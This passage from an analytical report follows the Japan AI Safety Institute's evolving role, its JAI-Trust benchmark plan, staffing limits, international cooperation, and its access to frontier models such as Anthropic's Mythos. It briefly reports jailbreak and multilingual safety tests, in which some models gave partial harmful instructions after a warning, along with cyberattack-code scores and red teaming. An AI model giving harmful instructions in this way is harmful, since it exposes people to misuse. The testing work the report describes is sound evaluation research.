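
Sekine argued that developers can't impose a definition of safety, because users ultimately decide what is safe, but that developers still need something concrete to work with. The plan was to publish the training data and keep the test data secret inside the platform, so developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

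The volunteers were to agree on designs and produce samples by March 2026, then build the full benchmark by March 2027. Murakami called it the foundation of the institute's future evaluation work, but in May she gave no size or results, and JAI-Trust is for now a plan supported by volunteers. Sekine's timetable also left open how the project would continue after March 2027, a serious gap because AI benchmarks go out of date quickly.

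One alternative is to generate new questions continually. In October 2026 NICT, the software company Preferred Networks and the cloud provider Sakura Internet announced that they would bring such a system into practical use, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). The system automatically keeps testing a model with borderline questions, and the partners hope to have it running in the next fiscal year. The institute would probably benefit from using both a fixed benchmark, which makes it easier to compare models fairly, and new questions, which are harder to prepare for.

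### How the institute's role changed

In her May 2026 slides, Murakami said the institute would help spread trustworthy AI products and make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards. It would also help prevent threats to national security, such as AI that endangers people's lives or property, by collecting and sharing information early. This description of its purpose hardly appears in the 2024 version. To achieve these aims, the institute would develop its own measures of AI safety, evaluate AI itself, gather and analyse information, and cooperate internationally.

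It isn't clear how official the security role is. Murakami listed it among the institute's roles on one slide, but wrote on another that the new mission was under consideration. Six weeks later, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) still described the institute's job as supporting public and private efforts, much as in 2024. The organisation chart had changed more. The secretariat had six teams in March, with names such as "framework" and "standards", but by July it had three groups, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification.

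The change started before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, although the model looks like the obvious cause. On 19 December 2025, almost four months before the unveiling, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a drastic strengthening of the institute. She cited growing anxiety about AI safety and set a target of 200 people, to match Britain. Four days later the cabinet adopted its first basic plan for AI, which called for doubling the staff immediately and for technical evaluation of AI models. Murakami's March 2026 slides on becoming more like the British institute quote the prime minister's order, so the new ambition came at least partly from the prime minister.

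Anthropic's Mythos model made the work more urgent and shifted attention to cyberattacks. In May Murakami gave the model its own slide, noting that the company had held back its release because of its hacking ability. She wrote that the most advanced AI was beginning to exceed human speed and scale in finding software weaknesses and supporting attacks. She concluded that such models therefore needed practical testing, and noted that Britain was already doing it. This is a shift in emphasis from her earlier warnings about companies that are too afraid of AI.

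The rest of the government responded mainly by seeking access to Mythos for defence. In mid-May, an Anthropic executive promised to cooperate with Japan against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*. On 2 June, the finance minister said that the government and several financial institutions had gained access to the model, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Later that month, the government published a draft revision of the basic plan, only half a year after the original. It highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with models like Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

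### Does the institute test frontier models?

The institute probably does not test AI models independently yet, apart from joint exercises with other countries. In its March 2026 report, it said it would start building an environment for third-party evaluation, and that this would lead to evaluating the misuse of frontier AI (the most capable models). In May, Murakami still described this as work in progress. No public document from the following months shows that independent testing has begun, though the institute could be testing models without announcing it.

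Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) described the purpose of the government's access as strengthening Japan's cyber defences, which is different from having a safety institute measure what the model can do. The institute has had its own agreement with Anthropic since October 2025. The summary in Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes an agreement to exchange information and good practice on evaluation methods, but doesn't mention access to models.

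The main obstacle is capacity, and the bluntest published criticism of it comes from the government. In a slide for the JAI-Trust event, available on the Japan AI Safety Institute's website, the Cabinet Office calls the institute's budget and staff "overwhelmingly" smaller than those of Britain and the United States. The slide lists 31 staff, including people who also hold posts elsewhere, and a supplementary budget of 380 million yen for fiscal 2024. Britain's institute started with £100 million (about 20 billion yen) and had 90 specialists in September 2025, not counting other staff.

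That is more than 50 times the Japanese figure, but the comparison is rough because the British figure is initial funding and the Japanese one is a single supplementary budget. The gap with the United States is less certain because the Cabinet Office used a 2024 figure of about 30 American staff, half the institute's own more recent count.

Murakami's slides include a plan to double the institute's staff to about 60. No later headcount is available, so it's unclear how much the institute has grown. Even 60 would be less than a third of the prime minister's target, and civil-service pay limits make hiring hard. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer who leads the political party Team Mirai, made a similar point in an October 2026 interview with Toyo Keizai Online, when he called on public bodies in general to review how they treat highly specialised staff.

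Hiring more people alone wouldn't be enough. According to the Cabinet Office slide, the British institute also has privileged access to leading models and priority access to computing power. Without similar arrangements, a Japanese institute with 200 people could test only what anyone else can buy or download. That would be enough for most of the chatbots and robots in Murakami's examples, but not for checking the next model like Mythos before its release.

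## Her case for international cooperation

Murakami saw cooperation as a way to keep companies from duplicating work. At the April 2024 round table in Japan Spotlight, she said that AI has no borders and that many Japanese companies already offer services around the world. Each country's rules keep changing, as does the balance between soft law (non-binding guidance) and hard law (binding statutes). She thought it was a waste of resources for each company to track these changes alone, and that companies should instead tell the Japanese government what they learn abroad so that it can pass the information on to everyone.

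International cooperation depends on companies being willing to share information, and Murakami said Japanese companies were very bad at it. She distinguished competitive areas, such as a company's own technology, from non-competitive ones, such as the situation in each country where it wants to operate. At IBM, she had been surprised that American companies exchanged information with rivals in non-competitive areas and appealed to the government together. Asked for a few key words, she chose cooperation in non-competitive areas.

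She is right about the waste, since a foreign law means the same thing for every company that has to follow it. But a company that has paid lawyers to interpret the law gains little by sharing the answer with rivals who offer nothing back. Her other suggestion, to centralise the research, deals with this problem better. The benefit of joint appeals to government is more doubtful, because companies that lobby together may get weaker rules as well as clearer ones.

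As director, Murakami said J-AISI would work with its counterparts abroad and report developments there to Japanese businesses. In her May 2025 slides, she went further, writing that Japan could help make different countries' policies consistent by publicly comparing their guidelines and taking an active part in international meetings.

### What a crosswalk can do

The institute's main tool for comparing guidelines is the crosswalk, a table that matches the terms and requirements in one country's guidance to those in another's. In October 2024, Murakami presented a crosswalk between Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

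Fairness is an easy term to match between the American framework and the Japanese guidelines. The framework lists "fair, with harmful bias managed" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and the guidelines have a principle of fairness, which Murakami's slides explain with the single word "bias". A Japanese company that has checked its hiring tool for bias against women can therefore see which part of the American framework that check covers.

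Other terms match less closely. In Murakami's summary, the Japanese principle of safety includes reliability, robustness and the quality of training data, while the American framework lists "safe" and "valid and reliable" as separate characteristics. A good table shows this difference, but the company still has to work out what is missing.

Murakami's slides also show the American framework as a hub, through which Japan's guidelines can be compared with international standards and with Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework. Linking eight documents through one of them takes only seven tables, instead of the 28 needed to link every pair directly. The drawbacks are that small mismatches add up when a comparison passes through two tables, and that a major revision of the American framework would make every table out of date.

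A crosswalk also has no legal force. It doesn't oblige either government to accept a test that a company did for the other, so it makes the two sets of rules easier to understand but does much less to reduce the work of following them. Reducing that work would require countries to recognise each other's assessments. J-AISI says its staff are helping to develop an international standard for such assessments, ISO/IEC 42007. The institute also wants to standardise how people make crosswalks, and to extend them from guidance to things like test data.

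### The advantage of working in two languages

Murakami thinks Japan can make a distinctive contribution to language technology. At the round table, she recalled that Japanese researchers at IBM had been more prominent in language work than in other fields. She thought this was because native English speakers tend to build systems only for English, while Japanese researchers have to consider both English and Japanese from the start. In her view, understanding how the two differ makes it easier to add other languages. She said she personally believed this was "where Japan can win".

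One person's memory of one company is thin evidence, and the same reasoning applies to researchers in Seoul or Paris. Developers also now train a single model on text in many languages, so knowing how two languages differ probably matters less for building a model than it did when Murakami was at IBM. That knowledge still matters for testing, where someone has to judge whether an answer in Japanese is harmful or only evasive. Her argument seems stronger as a case for Japan's role in evaluation than as a forecast that Japanese companies will win markets.

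### The summit panels

Murakami discussed AI safety with her foreign counterparts several times in 2024, but no transcript or detailed account of her remarks at Stanford, Seoul, Asia Tech x Singapore or the UN seems to survive. Her October 2024 slides list the institute's meetings but not what she argued at them. Her institute was only two months old when she joined the directors of the older American and British institutes on a panel at Stanford, where countries also held separate talks. In Seoul, the Japanese side exchanged views with the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Germany, among others. The discussion at the UN was about AI safety.

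### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of these contacts. Murakami's slides from May and July 2025 date its first meeting, in San Francisco, to 10–11 November 2024, which is almost certainly a mistake. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026), a news article on a later workshop with South Korea, gives 20–21 November and notes that J-AISI's website posted the network's mission statement on the 20th.

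The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to Murakami, the United States called the group together and chaired it, while Britain ran the secretariat. She summarised its four priorities:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and sharing the results.
- **Testing:** developing common good practice, partly through joint tests.
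- **Guidance:** finding compatible ways to interpret tests of advanced systems.
- **Inclusion:** sharing information and tools so that more countries and groups can take part.

At the first meeting, the members also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, the findings of a first joint test, and a statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST.

### The multilingual tests

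Japan has contributed most clearly to the network's second joint test, which examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives the full account and lists Murakami among the contributors.

Singapore's institute led the exercise. The testers took 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and jailbreaking. They translated most of them into nine other languages, including Japanese, French, Telugu, and Kiswahili, and gave them to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then checked these judgements and overruled the model where they disagreed.

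Japan supplied 48 of the privacy prompts, from the AnswerCarefully collection. It also reran the Japanese test on its own, using the same settings in a slightly different computing environment, to see whether the environment affected the results. Australia did the same with the Mandarin test.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, including in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of training data. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In some languages, such as Malay and Cantonese, a model would begin with a warning and then give partial harmful instructions.

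The more useful findings were about how to test. Literal translation wasn't good enough. For instance, an English name in a Japanese prompt mixes two languages and makes the test less effective. The judging model was a reasonable start, but people needed to check its results, especially on subtle harms. In an earlier summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes likewise reported that people with language expertise had caught errors in the automated results. In Japanese, as in Korean, French and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would seem impolite, so a judge who expects a clear "no" could easily misread the answer.

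These findings support half of Murakami's argument about language. Testing in many languages requires people who know them, and no single country has speakers of them all. But the findings don't show that Japan has a special advantage, since Singapore led the work and eight other participants contributed.

The results are also fairly rough, because Vij and colleagues based them on one run per language and most languages had few human reviewers. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. In May 2025, Murakami wrote that the joint testing had produced some results across models, languages and fields, but that problems remained with the scientific method of evaluation.

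### New names in London and Washington

Political changes in Britain and the United States soon tested Murakami's case for cooperation. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kiuchi (2025) noted both changes that July in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies*, a set of slides for foreign journalists. Murakami's slides from a week earlier still describe the two bodies as AI safety institutes and don't mention the new names.

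In her May 2025 slides, she noted that the new administration had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and that Congress was considering a ten-year pause on state AI rules. But she presented this as news about regulation and didn't discuss what it might mean for the network. She doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the renamings either, so it's unclear whether they worried her.

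The network dropped "safety" from its name when it met in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership stayed the same. The UK AI Security Institute says the network now aims to strengthen the science of evaluation and build internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do.

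Members have continued to meet under the new name. In February 2026, they met in India and published a document on where they agreed and disagreed about evaluation. They agreed, for example, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose, which is sensible but shows how basic the common ground still is. They have also met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

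### The workshop with South Korea

J-AISI held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's institute on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty researchers and engineers from the two institutes met to build a basis for regular exchange. 春夏冬 summarised the notice J-AISI published about the workshop on 16 October.

On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and its evaluations of models and systems, and the Japanese side covered the trials by its sector groups. The second day was about testing models. The Japanese team explained JAI-Trust, its planned benchmark, and the two sides discussed evaluation across languages and cultures. The Koreans then introduced their red teaming of multimodal models. J-AISI could probably learn from this, since its own worked example of red teaming uses a text system.

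The notice gave no joint plan or timetable, and 春夏冬 names two of Murakami's deputies, not Murakami, as the opening and closing speakers. The article, dated 23 October, still lists her as the institute's part-time director. The event was a useful start to cooperation between two countries with similar problems. South Korea's institute is also short of staff, with only six technical evaluators, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

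### How much depends on Washington and London

The record so far suggests that technical cooperation can survive political change. The United States hosted the San Diego meeting under an administration that had rejected much of its predecessor's AI policy. In October 2025, Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said that cooperation in the network remained strong despite the American changes (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, the US State Department brought 11 American representatives there the following January for four days of talks on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

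But the cooperation survived partly because it changed. NIST describes the network in terms of reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, which aren't in Murakami's summary of the original mission. A group that focuses on measurement is also easier to keep together, because its members don't have to agree on which risks matter most or what to do about them.

The work that has gone well also didn't require anyone's permission. The multilingual test used two models that anyone could download. Membership of the network doesn't give access to the most capable closed models, and even Britain reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1.

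Japan has sought access directly from companies. J-AISI signed a memorandum with OpenAI in May 2026, after an earlier one with Anthropic. Japan and South Korea were the first Asian countries in an OpenAI programme that gives selected governments its latest models for cyber defence, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. These arrangements make Japan less dependent on the UK, but more dependent on two American companies and on what the US government allows them to share.

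J-AISI can do some testing without special access. By October 2026 it had measured how well models write code for cyberattacks, 春夏冬 notes. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, averaged 2.80 points out of 16, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI has also built ties without going through either government, such as by training with a cybersecurity centre for Southeast Asia and bringing private Japanese security companies to a red-teaming challenge in Singapore.

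Murakami's distinction between competitive and non-competitive areas helps explain the pattern, though she applied it to companies, not governments. Translation guidelines and scoring methods are non-competitive, so governments share them readily. Details of how a new model could break into a power grid are valuable to attackers and rival states, so governments have good reasons to keep them secret. As the institutes turn from safety towards security, more of what they learn will probably be sensitive in this way.

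Japan's government is moving toward the same view. In November 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi called international cooperation essential because AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control cross borders, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Cooperation on those risks would require much more trust than sharing notes on foreign regulations. A good test would be whether Japan gets to examine an unreleased frontier model with other institutes and see the full results, which nothing public suggests it has done.
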